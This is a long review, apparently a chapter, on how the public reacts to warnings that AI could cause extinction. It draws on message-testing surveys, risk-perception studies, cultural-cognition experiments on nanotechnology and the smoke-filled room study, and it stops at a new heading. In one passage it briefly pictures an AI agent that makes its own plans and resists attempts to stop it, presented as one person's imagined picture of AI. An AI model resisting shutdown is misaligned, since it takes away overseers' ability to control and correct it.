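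Another proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. In an old story, a king agrees to give a man one grain for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third and so on. The request sounds modest to the king, but the last square alone needs more than nine quintillion grains. Similarly, people may fail to see how fast AI could advance if each system helped build a better one, and so dismiss a scenario set a few years away as unrealistic.

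People who misjudge growth could doubt that a catastrophe will happen soon. But losing your job to AI also depends on AI improving quickly, and messages about job loss came first. Wilson cites a 2023 survey in which 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Many listeners therefore already accept the part of the argument that they supposedly can't imagine, though they may expect it to take longer.

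The remaining reason is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves. Most people have had a job, and every adult has been a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation fits the results best, although not perfectly. Messages about children ranked second even among people without any, perhaps because people can care about other people's children without relating the subject to themselves. The explanation would also predict strong results for mental health, which is a very personal subject.

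Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all three reasons from research on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence for them on AI. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks extinction is improbable will naturally choose a message about jobs. Participants in the Hoes and Gilardi experiments did consider existential risks less likely than immediate ones. People who think this may be wrong, but they don't have to fear death or misunderstand exponential growth to choose the message about jobs.

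### What people say when they disagree

In its follow-up survey on the 2023 statement, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, then sorted the written answers of the 342 who disagreed. The two most common reasons were that other problems mattered more and that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Slightly fewer people (21.6%) said that AI was not a threat yet.

"Not yet" is a reason to wait only if there will be a clear warning and enough time to respond to it, and few people said whether they expected either. Some may have assumed there would be both. Others may have been thinking of the chatbots they knew and answering about AI as it is now.

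Fewer (8.8%) said that people would keep AI under control, and the same share pointed to its benefits. Only 5% thought AI would be incapable of causing harm, usually because it would have no feelings or awareness. Only 2.9% called the idea science fiction, though campaigners often expect people to laugh at the argument because of films. People may not know why they reject an idea, however, or may prefer to give a more respectable reason.

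Among people who disagreed, 43.3% of younger respondents said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of older ones, and many answers mentioned climate change. This might help explain the low agreement among Harvard undergraduates. However, Rethink Priorities noticed the pattern while exploring the data and recommended checking it in a larger sample.

The wording of the statement may also have produced some of these answers, because it prompts people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The message test required a comparison too. A person who ranks extinction below jobs in one survey and says in another that climate change comes first may have a settled view of what matters most, which new information about AI might not change.

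These people had read one sentence, not a full argument, so the survey doesn't show why anyone would leave a talk unconvinced. Wilson heard somewhat different objections from friends and relatives, including that people always fear new technology and the catastrophe never comes. He came to think that most sceptics don't understand the risks, but someone who thinks climate change is more urgent may understand them.

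### Comparing the talk with the texts

The average estimate rose by about six points after an hour with Soares at Harvard, and by 6.8 points after a single article or video in the Observatory's online study. AI Impacts, which also tested online readers, got a rise of only 1.3 points. The two online results differ more from each other than either does from the Harvard result, so the talk's advantage over a few paragraphs on a screen is smaller than it seems.

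Equal changes in percentage points can represent different amounts of persuasion. One way to compare them is by odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. On average, the Observatory's participants went from 13.5% to 20.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6, while the Harvard audience went from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies them by about 1.3. Taken at face value, these averages suggest that the articles and videos changed people's minds more than the talk did.

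Differences in method probably explain some of the variation. Wilson had no earlier answers to compare with, and the Observatory had no comparison group, so their figures could include the effect of asking leading questions straight after a warning. Hoes and Gilardi compared their readers with people who had seen no headlines, and found a small change. The experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also read randomly assigned texts, and their views barely changed.

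The change among the Harvard newcomers is harder to dismiss. The 15 who had known a little rose by 12 points, more than the average online reader. They had an hour to follow the argument and could hear the speaker answer objections. They had also chosen to come, whereas most online participants had signed up for surveys in general and happened to get one about AI. People who choose to attend a lecture on extinction may be unusually willing to change their minds in that direction.

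They were also in a room with the speaker and perhaps 180 other people, so they may have felt pressure to give the answer he wanted or noticed that others seemed worried. The format of the question could also have enlarged the change, because someone who started in the 40–60% range and became slightly more worried had to choose between no change and a jump of about 20 points. The date may matter too, because an argument about powerful AI probably sounded more plausible in March 2026 than in December 2022.

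All these differences occur together, so nobody can tell from the results how much each contributed. An organiser could separate some of them by randomly assigning people who sign up for a talk to attend it, read a transcript at home, or hear a talk on another subject. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of being there, and comparing either with the third would show whether the argument had any effect. If all three groups answered with the same slider or the same set of ranges, the answer format could not create a difference between them.

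Asking participants again a few months later would also help. None of these studies did, although Gates had done so with the machine-learning researchers. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to last, but that research was not about AI.

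## Why some dangers alarm people at once: studies of how hazards are rated

In the 1970s, long before pollsters asked about AI, psychologists wanted to know why the public feared some dangers so much more than others. Nuclear power puzzled them because risk experts considered it fairly safe and many other people did not. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate nuclear power, handguns, lawnmowers and many other hazards in the same way, to see what the most frightening ones had in common.

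### Thirty hazards and nine qualities

*Rating the Risks* (1979) reports how four groups judged the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation), students, members of a service club called the Active Club, and experts on risk. Each person ranked the items from least to most risky, then gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others against it, so a hazard that seemed 20 times as risky got 200.

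The three lay groups agreed that motorcycles and handguns were very risky and that vaccinations and home appliances were fairly safe. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts considered nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but they considered surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier.

The researchers found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' scores followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean yearly deaths. Lay people's scores were only moderately related to the estimates.

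Part of the difference came from how lay people imagined a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the time, put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with a chance of about one in two million in a given year. The comparison is a little unfair to the public, because prompt deaths exclude people who die of cancer years later, and respondents may have counted them.

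Few of the other hazards could cause a disaster on that scale, so the researchers also had people rate all 30 on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether they can think about it calmly or dread it. People rated nuclear power at or near the bad extreme on all nine. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful.

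The experts rated these nine qualities much as everyone else did, but their risk scores were unrelated to any of them. The League members' and students' risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. An expert and a League member could therefore agree that a nuclear accident would be catastrophic and hard to control but disagree about how risky nuclear power was, because only the League member counted those qualities as part of the risk.

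Many of the nine ratings overlapped. Risks that people take voluntarily, for example, usually also seemed well known and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many overlapping ratings, and two dimensions were enough to summarize them. One is dread risk, the degree to which a hazard seems catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and involuntary. The other is unknown risk, the degree to which it seems new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood by science.

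A hazard can score high on one measure and low on another. The 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes a study of about 90 hazards. People in the study considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They thought microwave ovens had delayed and little-known effects but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Dread influences what people want done about a hazard more than unfamiliarity does. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reports that when people dread a hazard more, they want its risks reduced more and regulated more strictly. Cars kill far more people than nuclear power but evoke little dread, so anyone predicting from deaths alone would wrongly expect people to want stricter regulation of cars than of nuclear power.

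The two factors don't fit every hazard equally well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For two of these four hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor instead of being part of the dread factor.

The original studies also averaged the ratings within each group, so they help explain why nuclear power frightens people more than lawnmowers do, but not why it frightens one person more than another.

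### Where people place AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, are among the few researchers who have measured both dread and unknown risk for AI. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards, including malware, identity theft, internet browsing and generative AI. The workers first said how risky each hazard was, then rated it on five qualities related to dread and four related to unknown risk.

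Of the seven hazards, only generative AI fell in the high-dread, high-unknown part of the map. Yet the workers rated it and internet browsing the two least risky overall.

For all seven hazards, workers who felt more dread also rated the hazard as riskier. How unknown a hazard seemed made little difference to its risk rating. AI stood out mainly because it was unfamiliar, so workers could find it strange without finding it especially risky.

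AI's "high" dread is also relative, since none of the seven hazards inspired more than moderate dread. Carbone and colleagues compared AI with computer crime and browsing, and AI might have looked less dreaded on a map that included nuclear power. They also defined generative AI for participants as systems that create text, images or video, such as ChatGPT, so participants were probably not thinking about human extinction.

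### A chatbot or an agent

Suppose two sisters hear that AI could end humanity. One pictures the chatbot that helps her write emails. She chose to use it, she can close it, and its mistakes have never hurt anyone she knows. The other pictures a system that runs on a company's computers, makes its own plans and resists attempts to stop it. She never agreed to that risk and couldn't control it, and even experts seem unsure how such a system works. On the 1979 scales, the first sister's AI would rate close to a home appliance, and the second's closer to nuclear power.

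Two people may disagree about the warning before either has considered the argument, because one pictures AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they can't. Machine-learning researchers divide along similar lines, but they have usually thought about which picture is right, while someone hearing the argument for the first time may not notice that she has chosen one.

People judge X-rays and nuclear power very differently, though the physics is similar, and something like this happens with AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that these attitudes depend heavily on the use people have in mind. People tend to support AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis. They are more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance.

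*Suspicious of AI?* found that the degree of autonomy people attribute to AI helps predict whether they believe conspiracy theories about it. Belief in a conspiracy differs from fear of extinction, though, and people who are already suspicious may be quicker to see AI as having a will of its own.

A more direct test would have one group rate a chatbot and another rate an autonomous agent on the same nine scales. If the sisters are typical, the agent should score higher on both factors. Even this test wouldn't show which picture is accurate. Someone who thinks only of today's chatbot may be ignoring what companies are trying to build, and someone who pictures an unstoppable agent may be assuming what the argument has to prove.

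### Liking a technology and judging its risk

People may also judge a danger without considering its qualities. If they generally like something, they tend to think its benefits are high and its risks low, and if they dislike it, they tend to think the opposite. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the affect heuristic in two studies, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one, some participants judged the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities under time pressure, which gave them less chance to think. The higher they rated the benefits of something, the lower they tended to rate its risks, and this pattern was stronger than among participants with more time. In the other study, participants read texts that described only the benefits or only the risks of technologies such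 as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text gave them no new information about it. Reading that the risk was high also tended to make the benefits seem smaller.

The second result is hard to explain as careful reasoning. A powerful medicine can be both useful and dangerous, so learning that it works well is no reason to think it has few side effects.

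This could be a particular obstacle to the argument that AI is dangerous partly because it will be so useful. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may hear how capable future systems will be and feel reassured. The heuristic can also mislead people in the other direction. A person who hates AI-generated pictures, or whose employer has forced a bad AI tool on the office, may find it easier to believe that AI could cause extinction, even though their reasons for disliking it are unrelated to that risk.

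Studies of AI show a similar pattern, though they don't prove that feelings cause it. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that AI's perceived social value and perceived social risk have opposite effects on people's views of it. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people's overall views of AI depend more on how useful they think it is than on fears about safety or harm. Someone's first reaction to AI's risks may therefore depend partly on whether AI has been useful to them.

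In a national US survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that respondents saw both risks and benefits in AI.

An emotional reaction can still be justified. *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning* uses dread, unknown risk and the affect heuristic to explain public fear of radiation and nuclear waste, but it also warns against dismissing legitimate concerns as irrational.

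### Which people worry about AI

People's age, sex or politics might predict how they will react to the risks of AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to sort Americans by their concerns. It uses answers that 5,255 adults gave to Pew Research Center in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate content, weaker human connection and job losses. Three more covered trust in AI, its regulation, and whether people felt more excited or more concerned about it.

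A statistical method grouped people with similar patterns of answers into four profiles. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8% of adults), was typically "very concerned" about each problem. Those in "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%) were typically "extremely concerned" about each one, and "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) were usually "somewhat concerned". The remaining 10.6% were called "AI Ambivalent", although they were the most excited about AI and trusted it most.

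The number of profiles, four, is partly the researchers' choice. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven profiles, the most they tried, but adding a fifth created a group with only 1.5% of the sample. The profiles are a useful summary of common answers, but people just either side of a boundary may have more in common with each other than with the rest of their own group.

Sex was the clearest predictor of belonging to the least concerned group, the AI Ambivalent. Men had about twice the odds women did of being in this group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists. Black respondents had 40% higher odds than white respondents of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists. Education made almost no difference to which group people were in.

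Earlier surveys, including those covered by Dreksler, Law and colleagues in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found older adults more concerned about AI. The Pew data show a more surprising pattern, in which people aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the least concerned group or the most concerned one. An average would hide this because it would show only whether older people were slightly more or less worried overall.

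Together, these characteristics predict very little. The model used ten of them, including party, income and region, and scored 0.025 on a standard measure of fit, where zero would mean they didn't help at all.

Travis M. reached a similar conclusion in *Study Report*, written for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In October 2025 he asked 403 Americans about 16 concerns. Only being a woman and being spiritual were noticeably associated with more concern overall, and the full set of traits accounted for just 8% of the variation. Neither political views nor how much people said they knew about AI predicted their concern. But very few participants called themselves experts, so the study could have missed a difference between experts and everyone else.

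In the Pew data, people who worried more about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as bigger problems where they lived. This could reflect general anxiety, values that make many dangers look serious, or a tendency to choose the strongest answer on a survey.

In the table from Rafe and colleagues, concern about speeding and phone use is nearly the same in the Extreme Alarm group and the Concerned Pragmatists, and the main difference is between these two groups and the other two. Concern about driving therefore rises less steadily with concern about AI than the paper says.

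Anxiety about AI is also more than distrust of technology. *Revalidation of the Cyber Fear and Paranoia Scale*, based on answers from 433 adults, found that worries about AI and digital dependence formed a separate group from general distrust of technology. This result describes which questions people tended to answer similarly, so it doesn't show whether anxious people have more of these worries.

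Trust and experience probably matter too. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) identifies both as key influences on Americans' attitudes toward AI, and *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists trust and familiarity among the main influences on risk perception. But people who dislike AI may avoid it, so lower worry among users wouldn't show that using AI made them less worried.

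The effect of trust depends on whom a person trusts. Biały and colleagues found that trust in institutions can substitute for trust in AI. Someone who trusts hospitals, for example, may accept an AI diagnosis without knowing how the system works. A person who hears that AI could cause extinction may stay calm if they trust companies and regulators, but become alarmed if they trust the scientists giving the warning. The University of Wisconsin–Madison found that AI was not a polarised issue in the United States, but that Republicans and Democrats differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

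### General worry and fear of extinction

None of the nine questions behind the four profiles mentions extinction or loss of control, so a person in the Extreme Alarm profile may be extremely concerned about fake videos and stolen data but consider human extinction science fiction.

Biały and colleagues remark that the studies of attitudes to AI they reviewed almost never cover artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. There is therefore much less evidence on which traits go with fear of extinction than on which go with general worry about AI.

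The available evidence suggests that general worry is far more common. In the Clearer Thinking study, three quarters of participants had an average score above "somewhat concerned". PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* takes its title from the main result of a June 2023 survey of 402 US residents by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano.

The two kinds of worry are still related. People who worried more about any one of the 16 concerns on Travis M.'s list, which included superintelligence, tended to worry more about all the others. Superintelligence worried people less than misinformation, scams or authoritarian control, though on average they were at least somewhat concerned about it. But the short definition of superintelligence described only AI that outperforms humans in nearly everything, and someone could worry about that because it might take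 jobs.

Age may affect general concern about AI and views on extinction risk differently. In the Pew data, adults under 30 did not differ clearly from those aged 30 to 49 in their general concern, yet the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree with the 2023 statement on extinction. Their disagreement may reflect their priorities more than their estimate of the risk.

The kind of knowledge people have may also matter, since someone can know how to use AI, or even build it, without knowing the argument that it could escape control. Self-rated knowledge of AI didn't predict general concern among the Clearer Thinking participants, but the experts in Severin Field's survey who knew the safety literature were somewhat more concerned about catastrophe.

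People also tend to think that AI threatens others more than themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. The Italian workers similarly thought they were less at risk from cyber threats than other people of their age and skill, and those in IT thought so most strongly. This view can be sensible for scams or job losses, which affect only some people, but not for extinction, which would spare nobody. Someone used to thinking of AI as other people's problem may not notice the difference.

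Distrust of AI can make extinction seem less likely. When Pew asked whether AI or humans would drive better, the Moderate Skeptics rated AI's driving lowest, lower than the Extreme Alarm group did. A person who doesn't trust AI to steer a car may want strict rules for it and still find it hard to believe that it could take over the world.

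## The same facts, opposite reactions: the nanotechnology experiment

In December 2006, Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and four colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology, the making of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Of those asked, 53% had heard nothing at all about it and another 28% had heard "just a little". The experiment was close to a first hearing for these people, although the risks were to health, privacy and the environment, not to humanity's survival.

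Earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly approved of it. Some researchers concluded that everyone else would also approve as they learned more. Kahan's group expected the same facts to divide people according to their values. The group published its experiment in Nature Nanotechnology as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), a working paper on the same experiment, gives detailed figures.

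### Measuring values and giving people the facts

The researchers measured values on two scales. People who score high on the hierarchy scale think authority should depend on rank and fixed social roles, while low scorers, called egalitarians, want smaller differences in wealth and status. People who score high on the individualism scale think everyone should look after themselves without interference. Low scorers, called communitarians, think society should provide for its members and may limit their choices to do so. The researchers split each scale at the median, so two people with nearly identical answers could get opposite labels.

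About 1,500 participants read only a short description of nanotechnology. About 350 others read the same description plus a paragraph on its benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease, and a paragraph on its risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, and whether by a little or a lot. The answers form a scale from 1 to 4, with higher numbers favouring the benefits.

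In a before-and-after study like the one at Harvard, people may change their answers to seem open-minded. Kahan and his colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, but that method can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

### How far the groups split

On average, the facts made no difference. Beneath the average, people with different values moved in opposite directions, as these mean scores show.

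| Participants | Description only | Benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Among those who read the facts, hierarchical individualists scored 0.24 points higher than egalitarian communitarians. About one in four hierarchical individualists choosing an answer one step more favourable would create the same gap. That is a noticeable difference for two short paragraphs to produce, but both groups' averages still lie between "risks slightly outweigh benefits" and "benefits slightly outweigh risks".

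The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's claim of strong confirmation suggests. Dividing 350 informed people into four combinations of values leaves fewer than 90 in each on average. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Even then, the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

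In this experiment, the gap between white and Black participants grew from 0.35 points to 0.74, a larger change than between any of the cultural groups. Yet Kahan (2010), in *Fixing the Communications Failures*, writes that cultural differences explain disagreement about environmental risks more completely than race, sex, income or ideology. Kahan's team points out that race and values are related, but Black participants may also have had different experiences of industry and government. The estimate is also uncertain, because only about 40 Black participants would have read the facts if the sample matched the US population.

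*Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2007) describes informed participants as splitting along cultural and political lines. Liberals and conservatives did move apart, but the working paper reports no significant split between Republicans and Democrats.

The examples in the text may have affected which way each group moved. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a later experiment. When the researchers emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When they emphasised monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The benefits paragraph in the first experiment started with food containers, clothing and sporting goods, so starting with clean energy might have produced a different split.

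The team also tried a message meant to please everyone, about companies making money by cleaning up the environment, but it didn't unite the groups. Messages about using nanotechnology against arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons made people think nanotechnology was riskier, perhaps because reading about poison and weapons made the whole subject more frightening.

Kahan and colleagues found the same link between knowledge and approval that earlier polls had found. Among people who had read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, guns and pornography, which knowing about nanotechnology wouldn't explain. Individualists were more likely both to know about nanotechnology and to be relaxed about such risks.

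### What people stand to lose by disagreeing with their friends

Kahan attributes the opposite reactions to cultural cognition, the tendency to judge dangers in ways that fit the values of one's group. People find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than that it is harmful. An individualist who admires business has a reason to doubt that a new industry is dangerous, because accepting the danger would justify restricting it. An egalitarian who blames business for inequality has a reason to believe the same warning.

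Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, add an explanation based on a person's standing in their group. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who says he is anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither person's opinion can change the climate, so being wrong does them almost no harm, but disagreeing with colleagues may harm them a lot, and both may lose friends. According to this theory, they unconsciously look for evidence that lets them keep their group's position. The harm comes when millions of people do the same and can't agree on what to do about a real danger.

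This explanation fits climate change better than it fits nanotechnology. Most participants in 2006 had barely heard of nanotechnology, so few could have had friends with a known position on it. The researchers suggest that people instead associated it with more familiar dangers on which their group had a position. People hearing about AI risk for the first time might do the same. One person might be reminded of chemical companies that hid the harm they did, and another of officials who wanted to regulate everything.

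### Why scientific knowledge may not help

If people dismissed climate change because they didn't understand the science, those who understood more science should be more concerned and should agree with one another more. Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and took a test of basic science and arithmetic. One question was whether antibiotics kill viruses. Another said that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and asked for the price of the ball. (It is five cents, though many people say ten.)

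People who scored higher on the test were slightly less concerned about climate change overall. Hierarchical individualists rated its risk at 3.15 on average, while egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. Higher scorers were a little more concerned among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) but a little less concerned among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people who knew the most science, as it was for nuclear power.

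Test scores account for less than 2% of the variation in concern within either group, and the gap of more than four points between the groups has much more to do with values than with test scores. The researchers also tested general science and arithmetic, not knowledge of the climate, so they didn't show that learning about climate change drives people apart. They suggest that knowledgeable people are better at finding evidence for their group's view and explaining away the rest, but call this provisional and say it needs experimental testing. Perhaps people who know more science also follow politics more closely, and so know better what their side thinks.

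The result still makes it hard to attribute disagreement to ignorance. Machine-learning researchers are far more numerate than the general public, and they disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. They may disagree because the technical question is difficult, so their disagreement doesn't prove that loyalty to colleagues explains their views.

### The same arguments from different experts

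In summer 2007 the group ran a second nanotechnology experiment with about 1,600 adults. *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes its two stages. The first involved about 800 people. Half of them read two arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology until researchers knew more about its risks and one for continuing in the meantime. The other half read only a short description.

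This partial check on the original result produced mixed findings. Individualists and communitarians again moved apart, by 0.22 points on a six-point scale. Hierarchs and egalitarians moved apart by only 0.06, which could easily be chance, and the gap between liberals and conservatives didn't widen at all. When the researchers considered all the participants' characteristics together, neither value scale clearly predicted views of nanotechnology, but a general fear of environmental risks did. Values might still matter by making people more or less fearful of such risks. But the first experiment's results for hierarchy and ideology did not hold up well, even when the same team repeated the test.

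In the second stage, another 800 people read the same arguments, now attributed to university policy experts who were in fact fictional. Participants saw the experts' photographs and the titles of their books, such as *The War on American Manhood* for one and *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* for another. In separate tests, other people had already judged what values each expert seemed to hold.

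When an egalitarian expert wanted to suspend nanotechnology and a hierarchical one wanted to continue it, egalitarian and hierarchical participants moved further apart. When the experts swapped positions, egalitarian participants became more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical ones. When participants were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the split almost disappeared. Braman and colleagues conclude that an expert's apparent values influence people more than their own first reaction to an argument does.

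The pattern is striking, but the differences are again modest, with every group's average in every condition falling between 3.28 and 3.76 on the six-point scale. The book titles also made the experts' politics far more obvious than usual, and the researchers doubted that people would often encounter such a complete reversal outside a laboratory.

### Objections to cultural cognition

Participants who followed an expert with similar values may have been behaving sensibly. Most people can't check a claim about nanoparticles, and whether to suspend a technology depends partly on how much one cares about growth, safety and freedom. It is therefore reasonable to listen to someone who weighs those things as you do. Braman and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that people assume a like-minded expert knows more than they do. They also suggest that people learn from the expert's position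 what others like them believe, which is closer to the idea of group standing, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Trust in different sources can't explain the different reactions in the first nanotechnology experiment, because the facts had no named author. But people could still have had good reasons to react differently. They read that research on the risks was not yet conclusive, so they had to rely on what they already believed about new technologies. A person whose town had a polluting factory and a person who built a successful company may draw different conclusions from the same two paragraphs, even if neither is trying to protect anyone's status.

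Another objection is that the theory may describe only Americans. Critics of an older set of value scales found that Swedish and Portuguese translations did not measure values reliably or predict fears as the theory implies. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan suspects that his own scales would also do poorly abroad. One of their statements is a complaint about criminals and "welfare cheats", which may mean little to a Swede. He replies that researchers should write new questions for each country, and that the same values needn't produce the same fears everywhere. Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to disprove. If a study in Sweden finds no link between values and fears, a defender can always say that it used the wrong questions.

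The group's *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports an experiment with about 1,500 people in the United States and as many in England. Information about geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract climate change, reduced the cultural split over climate science. The result fits the theory, since individualists may accept a problem more readily when the proposed solution is an invention rather than a restriction. It also shows that more information doesn't always divide people.

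The anthropologist Steve Rayner questioned whether individuals have stable cultural values. In his view, the values belong to institutions, and people "flit like butterflies from context to context", arguing like individualists at the office and like egalitarians somewhere else. Kahan doubts this, but proposes a fair test, which is to move people between settings at random and see whether their fears change. He knew of nobody who had tried it. Random assignment would also help with a problem in every study of social circles, because people usually choose settings that already suit their values.

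### Has AI risk split people along political lines?

The University of Wisconsin–Madison, Clearer Thinking and Pew surveys show little sign so far that Americans' worry about AI depends on their politics. The Clearer Thinking survey may have missed a weak relationship because its sample was small, but the sample was large enough to detect one as strong as the political divide over climate change.

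These surveys are mostly about AI in general, so they can't rule out a political split over extinction. They measured party or ideology, not views on hierarchy and individualism. In the first nanotechnology experiment, people from different parties didn't differ significantly in their reactions, even though people with different values did.

One reason people haven't split may be that AI doesn't clearly belong to either side. An individualist may dislike regulation but fear a government that can watch everybody. An egalitarian who distrusts AI companies may believe that their products are dangerous, or may suspect that the warnings are advertising. If party leaders took clear and opposite positions, their supporters could follow them, as participants followed the fictional experts. The divide might appear first over what to do, since even people who expect a disaster, like the Baptist pastor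 Joseph Hutchinson, may not want AI to slow down.

Experiments on AI warnings may also have missed a split in how people reacted, because they reported averages. In AI Impacts' largest poll, people who lowered their estimate of the risk might have had different values from those who raised it, but the poll didn't measure values.

There is even less evidence on whether it matters who delivers the warning. Some people who work on AI risk worry that the public ignores the argument because so many of those making it are white men in technology. But Rethink Priorities found that women were more supportive than men of pausing AI research and more inclined to expect harm from AI, the opposite of what we would expect if listeners mainly followed people like themselves. This evidence is indirect, since women might be even more concerned if they heard the warning from other women.

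Because Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists, a warning signed by professors could persuade one party more than the other. The choice of comparisons could also send a political signal. The 2023 statement's comparisons leave out climate change, which some people on the left may take as a sign that the signatories don't care about it, but including it might have put off some people on the right.

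None of the online tests by AI Impacts, the Existential Risk Observatory, or Hoes and Gilardi varied only the speaker of a message. Researchers could do this fairly simply by measuring readers' values, then showing them all the same warning about AI, attributed at random to a trade unionist, an investor, a pastor or a climate scientist. If cultural cognition applies to AI, individualists should find the investor more persuasive, and egalitarians the trade unionist.

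## How other people's calm or alarm spreads: the smoke-filled room and message chains

People who hear that AI could end humanity often look to see how everyone else is taking it. If nobody else seems worried, they may find the warning harder to believe, or may just feel more awkward showing fear. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied this with a much simpler danger than AI.

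### Three students and some smoke

Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Of those who sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% did. In five of eight groups made up of three students and no actors, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

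A group of three should have been more likely than one person to report the smoke. If each student had behaved as students did alone, all three would have stayed seated only one time in 64, and nearly every group would have reported the smoke. Only eight groups took part, but luck would almost never produce a gap this large.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately have doubts but take everyone else's outward calm as a sign that the others know better. Each student is unsure about the smoke and tries to look relaxed while glancing at the other two. Because all three do this, each sees two calm people and concludes that there is probably no fire.

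The students may have misjudged the danger because the others looked calm, or they may have suspected a fire but not wanted to look scared. Grace (2021), replying to an essay that applies the experiment to AI, notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the first explanation. Students who stayed reportedly said they had thought it probably wasn't smoke, though people may prefer saying that to admitting embarrassment.

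The difference matters for AI because embarrassment should mostly disappear when people answer in private. Respondents to Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll answered online with no friends watching, yet most worried little or not at all. So fear of looking foolish cannot be the main reason for their calm. They could still have picked up that calm earlier from people around them who never mentioned the subject.

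Being around others doesn't always make people passive. The Psychologist describes a study in which Peter Fischer and colleagues showed 86 people what they thought was live video of men and women meeting in the next room. The team concluded that people are likely to help if they see that someone is in serious danger. The study tested helping a stranger, but it suggests that other people's calm has the most influence when the danger is hard to judge, as it is with AI.

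### Waiting for a fire alarm

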